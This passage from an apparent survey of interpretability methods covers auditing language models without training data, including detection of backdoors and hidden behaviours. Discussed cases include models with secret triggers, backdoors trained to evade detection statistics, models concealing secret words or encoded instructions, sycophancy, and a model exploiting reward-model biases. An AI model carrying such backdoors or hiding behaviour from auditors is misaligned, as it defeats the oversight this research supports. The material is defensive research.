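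An auditor can also build a reference model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts from any public model the auditor trusts and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour, including the effects of harmless fine-tuning, but it has no examples of a rare hidden behaviour to learn from. Prompts on which the two models still differ are therefore worth investigating.

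An auditor may not need the trigger itself if related prompts also produce some disagreement. In a Qwen model with a backdoor for obsessive Harry Potter fans, prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near misses to the trigger scored 3.7 above, which may be enough to attract attention. For two of the other three backdoors that the researchers trained themselves, near misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

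## Reading the weights of a single model

OpenAI released GPT OSS without a base model, so an auditor has no base weights to subtract from its weights. Researchers can't use subtraction to study pretraining either, because pretraining starts from random weights that developers rarely publish. In both cases, the researcher has only one set of weights to work with.

The simplest way to read a weight is to find the tokens in the model's vocabulary that it is most strongly associated with. Researchers can start there because they already know what a token such as "river" is, whereas they don't know in advance what the 1,700th number in an activation represents.

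### Projecting a weight vector onto the vocabulary

The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron has a read vector, which determines how strongly it fires on a given activation, and a write vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that strength. (Many recent models give each neuron two read vectors.) Vocabulary projection multiplies the write vector w by the output embedding matrix U, which has one column for every token:

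z = wU

The result is a score for each token. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. This is the logit lens applied to a weight instead of an activation, so it needs no input text.

Take a model with three numbers per vector and five tokens, and a neuron with w = (2, −1, 1).

| Token | Column of U | Score |
|---|---|---|
| river | (1, −1, 1) | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
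| shore | (1, −1, 0) | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| the | (0, 1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| tax | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 + 0 + 1 = −1 |
| loan | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 − 1 + 0 = −3 |

The neuron seems to raise the scores of words about water and lower the scores of words about money. If it fires with a strength of 0.5, it adds 2 to the score for "river" and nothing to the score for "the", which multiplies the probability of "river" relative to "the" by e² ≈ 7.4.

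That calculation assumes that the vector reaches the output unchanged. This is nearly true in the last layer, where only a normalisation step remains. But a neuron in layer 3 of 32 writes into a stream that 29 more layers will read, and it may mainly switch on other neurons, in which case its projection can be meaningless. The J++-lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used on weight differences corrects for later layers, but fitting it requires some text.

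Projection also suits some neurons better than others. A neuron that tracks the position in a list has no favourite words, yet its projection still has 50 highest-scoring tokens, and a reader who expects a theme may well find one. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use kurtosis to tell the two cases apart. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ,

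kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens have extreme scores. If the scores of 100,000 tokens follow a bell curve, moving 20 of them to 15 standard deviations above the mean raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 9.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median of these neurons had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B. The test is partly circular, because the earlier researchers chose these neurons by their vocabulary projections. But they also showed that disabling the neurons damages the model's knowledge of the concepts, which is independent evidence of the link. In OLMo 2, high kurtosis appeared early in pretraining and was concentrated in the middle and final layers, which agrees with the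 argument that projection works better near the output.

### Two sides of a neuron, and several meanings

The write vector shows what a neuron does when it fires, but not which inputs make it fire. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a unit that fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. The inputs and the promoted words together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

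They had a language model write descriptions from projections and compared them with descriptions based on the passages that activate a unit most. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sentences written to fit the description activated the neuron more than unrelated sentences did in 71% of cases with projection and 86% with passages, where chance is about half. Projection was better for predicting what a unit makes the model write. On one set of Gemma 2 SAE latents, a judge matched the description to the right output 57% of the time with projection and 49% with passages, where chance is a third.

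Projection also helped Gur-Arieh and colleagues find inputs that activate some "dead" latents, for which no such text had been known. A researcher without the training data could likewise use projection to get ideas for text that a public corpus lacks.

Many neurons have several meanings, and a single projection mixes them. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, searches for a vector close to the neuron's own but whose projection has higher kurtosis. It then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times in all. A simpler version that repeatedly reads off the top tokens and masks them did no better than chance. ROTATE also has to mask under-trained tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", because the search otherwise moves toward their unusual embeddings.

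For layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of ROTATE's directions had descriptions that correctly predicted text that activates the neuron, compared with 49% of SAE latents matched to the same neurons and 25% of random directions. In layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, the gap was smaller, 46% against 34%. Removing one direction from a neuron's read vector nearly eliminated the neuron's activation on the inputs tied to that direction and left its other activations almost unchanged.

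ROTATE finds its directions without text, but the descriptions in these tests were based on both the top tokens and activating passages from The Pile. The results therefore don't show how well someone could describe a neuron from its weights alone. The comparison with SAE latents is still fair, because one version of it used the same method to describe the directions and the latents.

### Singular vectors of the raw weights

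A whole matrix holds too many vectors to read one by one. Singular value decomposition can rank the directions in a raw matrix by their singular values σ, which measure their strength, as it does in a weight difference. But in a raw matrix, the strongest directions may come from general pretraining, and the random initial weights are still mixed in.

Those random numbers can hide a learned direction completely. Suppose the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix started as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. By random matrix theory, the matrix's largest singular value would be about 2 × 0.02 × √4,096 = 2.56. If training then adds a single term σuvᵀ, that term stands out from the noise only if σ is above about half that value, or 1.28. Subtracting a base model cancels the random part, so a much weaker term could have the largest singular value in the difference.

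Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this noise explains why WeightWatch became so unreliable without a base model. Its detection rates on five backdoored models ranged from 100% to no better than chance. On one model between these extremes, the monitor flagged only 6% of triggered prompts before the reply began, but 43% by the end of it. The raw directions evidently missed the trigger and sometimes detected the harmful reply instead, which is less useful for blocking it.

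Another drawback of singular vectors is that they must all be at right angles to each other, so a matrix can't have more of them than it has rows or columns. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so a researcher who wants one direction per concept needs a larger dictionary of directions.

### How WeightLens reads a transcoder

A transcoder supplies such a dictionary. It is similar to an SAE, but it imitates the feed-forward part of a layer rather than reconstructing an activation. It takes the same input as the feed-forward part, switches on a few latents and adds up their write vectors to approximate the output.

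Suppose a latent in an early layer has write vector w′ and strength s′ on some token, and a latent in a later layer has read vector r. The early latent's direct contribution to the later one is

s′ × (w′ · r)

The strength s′ depends on the text, but w′ · r is a fixed number that a researcher can compute from the transcoder's weights. If w′ · r is 3, the early latent adds 3 to the later latent's input for every unit of its own strength, ignoring normalisation and any route through attention.

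*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses these fixed connections in a method called WeightLens. WeightLens works from the first layer to the last and describes each latent by the tokens that activate it.

1. Compare the latent's read vector with the input embedding of every token, and keep the extreme outliers, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean depending on the model.
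2. Find earlier latents with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their descriptions to the list.
3. Run each candidate token through the model on its own, and keep those that activate the latent.

A latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which fires on the word "all", shows why the second step matters. The tokens closest to its read vector were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. But the latent was very strongly connected to one in layer 18 whose closest tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL".

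The third step removes many incorrect candidates, but it can also remove correct ones. Another latent fires on Python code that draws graphs. Its weights connect it to an earlier latent for "plots" and "plotted", but those words didn't activate it on their own, so WeightLens dropped them. WeightLens kept the token "receptor", which did activate it. The resulting description is true but misses the latent's main use.

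WeightLens could describe 59% of latents in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest mostly depend on context, particularly in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. The table compares WeightLens's descriptions with two sets based on activating passages. The scores are averaged over ten layers of Gemma and have a maximum of 1.

| What the score measures | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
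|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: text written from the description activates the latent | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: the latent fires more on matching natural text | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: the latent fires only on matching text | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: changing the latent changes the output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A list of tokens makes it easy to write text that activates a latent, which explains the first row. Purity is lower because text without those tokens can also activate the latent, as with the graph-drawing latent. WeightLens's scores cover only the latents it could describe, and activation-based descriptions did poorly on the others too.

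None of the three methods predicted much about the model's output, so an auditor shouldn't treat their descriptions as predictions of behaviour. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to redundancy, since changing one transcoder latent rarely has much effect.

WeightLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues present as independent of any dataset, needs no data only once a transcoder has been trained on activations from chosen text. As with an SAE, a concept missing from that text is unlikely to get a latent for WeightLens to describe. To use WeightLens on GPT OSS, a researcher would have to find a suitable transcoder or train one on substitute text.

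### Using text for latents that depend on context

The companion method, CircuitLens, explicitly uses activations. It collects 100 passages for each latent, covering both weak and strong activations, and calculates which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention. It masks the other tokens, groups the passages by the parts of the model that contributed, and has a language model describe each group.

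Tracing a latent's effect on the next tokens can reveal patterns that aren't apparent from the token that activates it. For example, one latent in layer 21 fires on the word "on" and certain verbs, and tracing showed that it helps the model write "the basis of" and "based on".

The choice of text still matters. With 24 million tokens from The Pile, CircuitLens had an average clarity of 0.43 over the same ten layers. Adding the WeightLens tokens raised it to 0.51, and using 2.3 billion tokens instead raised it to 0.62. The larger run also used the strongest activations rather than a range of strengths, so not all of that gain comes from the amount of text. Reading the weights partly made up for the smaller dataset, which helps anyone who has little text from the right domain.

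### Splitting the model's own matrices

Transcoders and SAEs are separate networks that stand in for parts of the model. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own matrices instead, into simple terms that each read one direction and write another:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

This looks like a singular value decomposition, but there can be more terms than the matrix has rows, the directions needn't be at right angles, and Δ holds the remainder. Countless sets of terms therefore add up to the same matrix, and the weights alone provide no basis for choosing among them.

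The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, can be split into two terms in more than one way. One split has a term that reads the direction (1, 0) and a term that reads (0, 1). Another has terms that read (1, 1) and (1, −1), suitably scaled. Both pairs add up to the matrix exactly. If the activations that occur in practice are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs one term for each activation and the second needs two. If the activations lie along the diagonals, the reverse is true. Which split is simpler therefore depends on the activations, so the method needs text to run the model on.

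Researchers have changed how parameter decomposition methods test which terms a model needs for a given input. The earliest method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated this from gradients. Stochastic parameter decomposition instead removes terms at random and checks whether the output changes. Its successor, introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), adds an adversary that looks for the most damaging removals.

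In this adversarial version, a second network gives every term an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Training then multiplies the term by a number between g and 1, which leaves a term with g = 1 intact and may shrink or remove one with g = 0. The model's predictions should stay the same whether training picks these numbers at random or the adversary picks them. Other parts of the loss penalise high importance, terms that are important on many tokens, and a large Δ.

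Testing many combinations reveals terms that cancel each other out. Removing two such terms together changes nothing, but removing either one alone ruins the prediction, so a test that only removed both would wrongly classify them as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights that they had trained on part of The Pile. They ended up with about 10,000 active terms, of which 205 were needed for an average token. Many were easy to interpret. One pair made the model attend to the previous token across several attention heads at once, which a study of individual heads would have missed.

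The decomposition was far from exact. Keeping only the terms with any importance raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The terms also held up reasonably well against 20 steps of the adversary's search but failed badly at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that complete robustness may not be desirable. Even so, an auditor couldn't assume that every supposedly unimportant term is safe to ignore.

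Even the analysis of the finished terms uses some text. Bushnaq and colleagues computed their "static" measure of how two attention terms interact almost entirely from the weights, but they had to take the sign of each term's typical activation from data. Without those signs, they couldn't tell whether the pair usually raises or lowers attention.

### How far parameter decomposition has scaled

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies parameter decomposition to only one matrix of Qwen3 8B, the largest model decomposed this way so far. It also splits all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, into 442,368 terms. The method learns the terms together with an SAE-like dictionary, so that each term is active only when its matching latent is. It trains the terms to reproduce the matrix's own output, which avoids backpropagating through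 all the later layers.

In a test of whether a term has a consistent meaning, a language model received four passages that activate the term and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Model (one matrix each) | Cao and colleagues' method | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

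The adversarial method's terms were close to meaningless on the two larger models. Better settings might help, because Cao and colleagues ran the method themselves on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had applied it to all of a model's attention and feed-forward matrices together. Cao and colleagues also tried a test more favourable to the method, counting a term as active only when its importance was above 0.01 or 0.1, but the results on the larger models stayed near chance.

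The improvement came with weaker guarantees, because Cao and colleagues don't require the terms to add up to the original matrix or the predictions to survive arbitrary removals. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, and a version based on transcoders scored 60% on Qwen, slightly above their main method. They also used 2 billion tokens of activations for each matrix, as much text as some researchers use for an SAE, so decomposing the weights at this scale doesn't reduce the need for data.

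### Directions that no input uses

A model's weights determine its output for every possible input, but they don't show which inputs will occur. Cao and colleagues point out that the weights also don't show which terms the model actually uses.

Suppose v is at right angles to every activation a that ordinary text produces. Then v · a = 0, and

(W + uvᵀ)a = Wa + u(v · a) = Wa

Adding the term uvᵀ changes the weights, perhaps by a lot, but not what the model does on ordinary text. Someone who ranks directions by strength could therefore spend weeks studying one that has no effect on the model's behavior there.

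Connections between latents have the same problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to correct them by giving more weight to pairs of latents that often fire together. The corrected values often differed greatly from the raw ones and depended on the dataset.

However, an auditor can't discard the unused directions, because a backdoor may work through a direction that is nearly absent from ordinary activations and strong only when the trigger is present. From the weights alone, such a direction can look just like a harmless remnant of the random starting weights. Projecting v onto the input embeddings might suggest a trigger to test, as it did for weight differences.

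## Language models trained to explain activations and weights

Most of the methods described so far produce a list of tokens or passages that a person has to interpret. Researchers can also train a second language model, the explainer, to describe in sentences the activations or weights of the model under study, the target. An auditor could then ask the explainer about information hidden in the target.

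An explainer is trained on examples that pair activations or weights with correct descriptions, and it doesn't need the target model's training data. Researchers can't write correct descriptions of behaviour they haven't discovered, so they train explainers on facts they already know about a model. An explainer is useful to an auditor only if its skill carries over to facts that aren't already known.

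Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced this approach for activations in 2024 and called it LatentQA. Their data consists of artificial conversations that include an instruction for the assistant's behavior, such as to talk like a pirate. The explainer receives activations from part of a conversation and answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", for which the correct answers come from the instruction.

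### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers to answer a much wider range of questions. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one of the target's activations at each placeholder. If h is the oracle's own activation there and v is the target's, the new value is

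h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the direction of v and the length of the vector already there, so the oracle can take activations from any layer, or differences between activations, without further adjustment. The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions, and others were yes/no questions about labelled texts, such as whether a statement is true. For the rest, which needed no labels, the oracle received up to 20 consecutive activations from ordinary text and had to write up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them. Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took the equivalent of 10 hours on one H100 graphics card.

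The main tests used fine-tuned models, although none of these activations came from one. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 that each hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. For a version of Llama 3.3 70B that obeys encoded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%, though prompting alone did better than both. The oracle also did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens at reading the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model.

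More varied training data helped. Karvonen and colleagues added the three kinds of example one at a time, and results were best with all three in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. To check that the gain didn't come only from having more examples, they fixed the total at 400,000 for Qwen3 8B and drew 60% of them from the unlabelled task. This oracle beat one trained only on labelled questions on most measures, and training on the full million examples did better still. Any public text can supply the unlabelled examples, so someone without the target's corpus can still produce them.

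The quality of the training questions also matters. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA's questions, so training on these questions may teach an oracle to guess. For their own dataset, they had Claude split a target's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Replacing web pages with the target's own reasoning in the unlabelled task raised it only to 0.274. Combining both changes with activations from several layers and a stronger injection raised the score to 0.435.

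### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions altogether. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of English where an SAE has its latents. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. Another, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector r(z). Training minimises the average of

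‖h − r(z)‖²

For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to favor explanations that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same pairs of explanations and activations.

This formula doesn't require the explanation to be true or readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente's team at Anthropic therefore first trained both models on Claude-written summaries of the text that preceded each activation. After this training, the explanations accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60% to 80%.

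The most relevant test for an auditor without training data used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with planted quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Synthetic documents about an invented research paper had taught it that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, favour these quirks. An auditing agent had to discover that the model had learned that its behaviour exploited known reward-model biases. In earlier work, agents with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) succeeded only when the SAE's training text included the invented research. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could succeed even when it was trained only on generic text.

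The verbalizer started as a copy of the quirky model, so its weights already encoded the invented research. This advantage is legitimate because anyone with an open-weight model can make the same copy. The choice of layer mattered more. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced explanations that named individual quirks but never mentioned reward models.

Anthropic has released natural-language autoencoders for four open-weight models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model read only the explanation of an activation, then choose the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the explanation with the text that produced the activation.

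| Target | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can be mostly wrong but still useful, because its themes are often right even when its details are invented. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a passage about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The percentages somewhat overstate how many claims are false, since a claim about what the model predicts next may be true of the model but have no support in the preceding text.

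When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased with longer training, even as reconstruction improved. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat on its own models. A different reward, based on how well an explanation narrows down the possible activations, slowed the increase on all three open models.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that directly rewarding true claims throughout training made the explanations vague. Doing so only in a final 50 rounds made them more accurate, with little harm to most other scores. They also tracked scores on several auditing tasks over 500 rounds on Qwen3 8B. Every score rose in the first 100 rounds, but two then fell: identifying when a book was written, and describing how the model had solved a mathematics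 problem. Reconstruction kept improving while those two scores fell, so an auditor can't use it to decide when to stop training.

### Making a fine-tuned model describe its own change

Language models can also be trained to explain weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, which makes a fine-tuned model itself answer a question about how it has changed, instead of feeding the weight difference into a separate model.

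1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each on data chosen so that the right answer to the question is known.
2. Train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights A, that makes every copy give its own right answer when added to it.
3. Add the same adapter to a model with an unknown change, and ask the question.

If copy i has the weight difference ΔWᵢ and the right answer to question q is yᵢ, the second step minimises the average of

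−log P(yᵢ | q), computed with weights W + ΔWᵢ + A

W and A are the same for every copy, so the adapter can succeed only by drawing on ΔWᵢ.

In the main test, each of 4,760 copies kept returning to one topic when the prompt began with a certain code. For example, one copy compared language models to basketball stars if the code started with 432. Goel's team trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and asked the other 100 "What topic were you trained on?" without the code. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real topic. Answers given with the adapter averaged 4.76. Answers to the same question without the adapter averaged 1.21, and guesses based on the replies to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38.

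This is much better than most text-based methods could do, because the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character, and scored 4.58 when that character appeared at a random place in the prompt. It worked on LoRA models with more directions per matrix than those it was trained on. On fully fine-tuned models, it did well for Gemma 3 4B but less well for Qwen3 4B.

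Goel and colleagues built a second set of 8,860 copies, each trained on 100 news stories about one event, and a new adapter recovered the headlines well. But an adapter trained to identify hidden topics was essentially useless for recovering headlines, and vice versa. An auditor rarely knows in advance whether a model has a secret topic, a false belief or a disabled refusal, and would need thousands of fine-tuned copies to prepare for each. Every training copy in the hidden-topic task also had a hidden topic, so the adapter never learned to report that a model has none.

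The method requires the base model, because the training copies start from it. With GPT OSS, an auditor could prepare an adapter for versions that other people have fine-tuned, but couldn't use it to learn what OpenAI's own fine-tuning changed.

### Reading raw weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to read a network's weights with no base model for comparison. Each row of each matrix becomes one input token, marked with the matrix it came from. The networks have only about 2,000 weights each, so an 8-billion-weight language model is about four million times larger.

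The explainer's first training task was to calculate a network's output. When it worked through a whole feed-forward block at once, its accuracy stopped at 45%. Using only the incoming vector, before the block adds anything to it, gives the right answer 45.1% of the time, so the explainer had learned to ignore the weights. Accuracy reached 99% when the explainer handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the steps in between.

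For auditing, Kabra's team trained a new version to answer questions about ten harmless faults, such as dead neurons, then tested it on networks with backdoors. Each score below is the probability that a backdoored network ranks as more suspicious than a clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Backdoor | Weight Oracle | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.889 | 0.927 |
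| The same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| The same, but much weaker | 0.774 | 0.445 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.744 | 0.516 |

The hand-made statistic, which combines measures of the attention matrices, outperformed the oracle only on the backdoor it suited. On a separate test of that backdoor, the paper reports 0.93 for the oracle and 0.752 for the best statistic. A simpler statistic, the overall size of the weights, scored 0.595 on the much weaker backdoor and below 0.5 on the others. The oracle performed more evenly across backdoors, which helps when the type of backdoor is unknown. But at the setting that caught 94% of the start-of-input backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks.

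General models may be able to read some weights without special training. In a technical report, Takehi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play, or the language a tiny transformer had learned. It couldn't tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could after inspecting their attention patterns.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude received the weights as plain text and had no tools. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a standard collection of vehicle and animal pictures, as the training data of two networks. But it also wrongly named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and mistook a classifier of satellite images for one of animal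 photographs.

Claude did find some real structure. It found that the output weights of the CIFAR-10 networks fell into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude found the groups in their new positions but still named the classes in the usual order, so every name it gave was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each set of weights, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, but its stated confidence fell from 90% to 45%. Most of these results come from single runs, and image classifiers are very different from language models.

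### Plausible answers without evidence

The chief objection to trained explainers, illustrated by Ahmed's scrambled network, is that a language model can produce a plausible answer whether or not the internals it received support one. Activation Oracles are especially prone to this because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, if an auditor asks whether the target believes the user is Russian, an oracle can simply agree. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider unprompted explanations better evidence because a natural-language autoencoder receives no question to guess from.

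Even a correct answer may not reveal anything new. Activations carry a lot of information about the preceding text, so an explainer may reconstruct that text and answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. Or it may combine clues that the target model represented separately into a conclusion the target never reached.

The most direct control is to give the explainer the original text instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this and found that, on some standard tests, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the explainer could learn from the text. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that the explainer can read a model's internals.

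A fairer test is to ask the oracle for something the text doesn't contain. The secret words in the Gemma models qualify, because they appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Invented biographies do too. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. On open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to 14% for the full oracle. This is evidence that the oracle gets some information from the activations, but most of its answers are still wrong.

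As another control, Lek and colleagues replaced each explanation with one for a closely related text that had a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". The right answer was initially 2 to 3 times as probable with the original explanation as with the replacement, and this ratio rose to roughly 3 to 11 within the first few hundred rounds of training. The explanations therefore depend on the particular activation, though text inversion could produce the same result.

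De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran a test whose results are harder to explain by text inversion. They used steering vectors, which push a model's writing towards a concept and don't come from any single passage. Using a natural-language autoencoder's explanations, a judge picked the right concept out of ten 93% of the time. Their own activation-inversion model scored 96%, but 0% when the judge was given the text it had produced for a different vector. The untrained model scored 20%.

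*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests oracles on models with a secret word by giving them activations from unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?". If an oracle still correctly names the secret word, the paper treats this as a sign of bias or fabrication. That interpretation is too strict for narrowly fine-tuned models, because Minder and colleagues found that such models carry traces of their training even on unrelated text. Activations from a copy of the model without the secret would make a cleaner comparison.

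Auditors also have to control for the wording of the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave an oracle activations from 16 replies in which the model had already committed to an answer. The oracle was right twice when asked what answer the model was going to give, and 11 times when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". The paper concludes that a failure means little unless the same wording has worked on a known case. The 11 correct answers are also weak evidence, because random guessing between the two words would get at least 11 out of 16 right about one time in ten.

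Repeating the question filters out some of the guesses. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the items remained. Agreement doesn't help when an oracle has a consistent bias, and some of their Qwen oracles answered "No" to nearly everything. The relative probabilities those oracles gave "Yes" and "No" were still informative. On one sycophancy test, the oracle's accuracy was 50%, but ranking the cases by those probabilities put a sycophantic case above an honest one 83% of the time.

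In many audits, the alternative to using an explainer is to read the conversation, and the evidence on whether an explainer helps beyond that is discouraging. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from two models, such as a coding mistake, and measured how edits to the prompt changed it. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would make a difference. It did no better with an Activation Oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

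Most of these behaviours were simple and already visible in the transcript, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage on hidden ones. It is still relevant to explaining why a model did something, which is a common use of explainers. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they used explanations to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. After the first 100 rounds, neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the score on this task. They suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. Someone with the weights can find that out by changing the prompt and running the model again.

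## Checking a finding when the training data cannot be consulted

Suppose a weight difference or an explainer's output suggests that a developer fine-tuned a model on marketing advice. An auditor who can't search the training data for examples can first test the method on models whose training is known, then run controls on the finding itself. There is little point in running the controls if the method fails on the known models.

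### Rehearsing on a fully open model

To rehearse, the auditor runs the whole procedure on a model such as OLMo as if its training data were missing, writes down the conclusions, and only then looks at the data. Zhong and Raghunathan did most of this with WeightWatch, which picks out conversations with extreme values along the directions that fine-tuning changed most. In OLMo, it picked out requests for Midjourney prompts and marketing strategies. The researchers then searched for the same words in Tulu v2, a dataset Ai2 used to fine-tune OLMo, and in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that supplied part of Tulu v2.

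| Keyword | Share of OLMo extremes | Share of Qwen extremes | Share of Llama extremes | Conversations in Tulu v2 | Conversations in ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 337 | 371 |
| Marketing | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 9,237 | 6,700 |
| Cooking | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2,984 | 1,294 |

Zhong and Raghunathan trace both topics to ShareGPT. The counts are consistent with this for Midjourney, since ShareGPT has enough examples to account for all of those in Tulu v2. But Tulu v2 has about 2,500 more marketing conversations than all of ShareGPT, so over a quarter of Tulu v2's marketing conversations came from somewhere else, unless the two datasets divide conversations differently.

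It is also easy to find a topic in the fine-tuning data, because more than 300,000 varied conversations will include most everyday subjects. Cooking appears in nearly nine times as many Tulu v2 conversations as Midjourney, but in less than a third as many of OLMo's extremes. A topic's prominence in WeightWatch's results is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the training data contained. A stricter rehearsal would also count how often each word appears in the million public conversations the researchers ran through the models, and how many of the method's suggestions are absent from the training data.

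Nobody outside Alibaba can do the last step for Qwen. Zhong and Raghunathan write only that Qwen's Midjourney conversations seem "to suggest the use of similar data". This is a guess, because Alibaba may have used a different collection of image prompts, or such requests may be so oddly formatted that they score high in many fine-tuned models. Some also score high in Llama. The evidence supports the narrower claim that these requests produce extreme values along directions that Qwen's fine-tuning changed.

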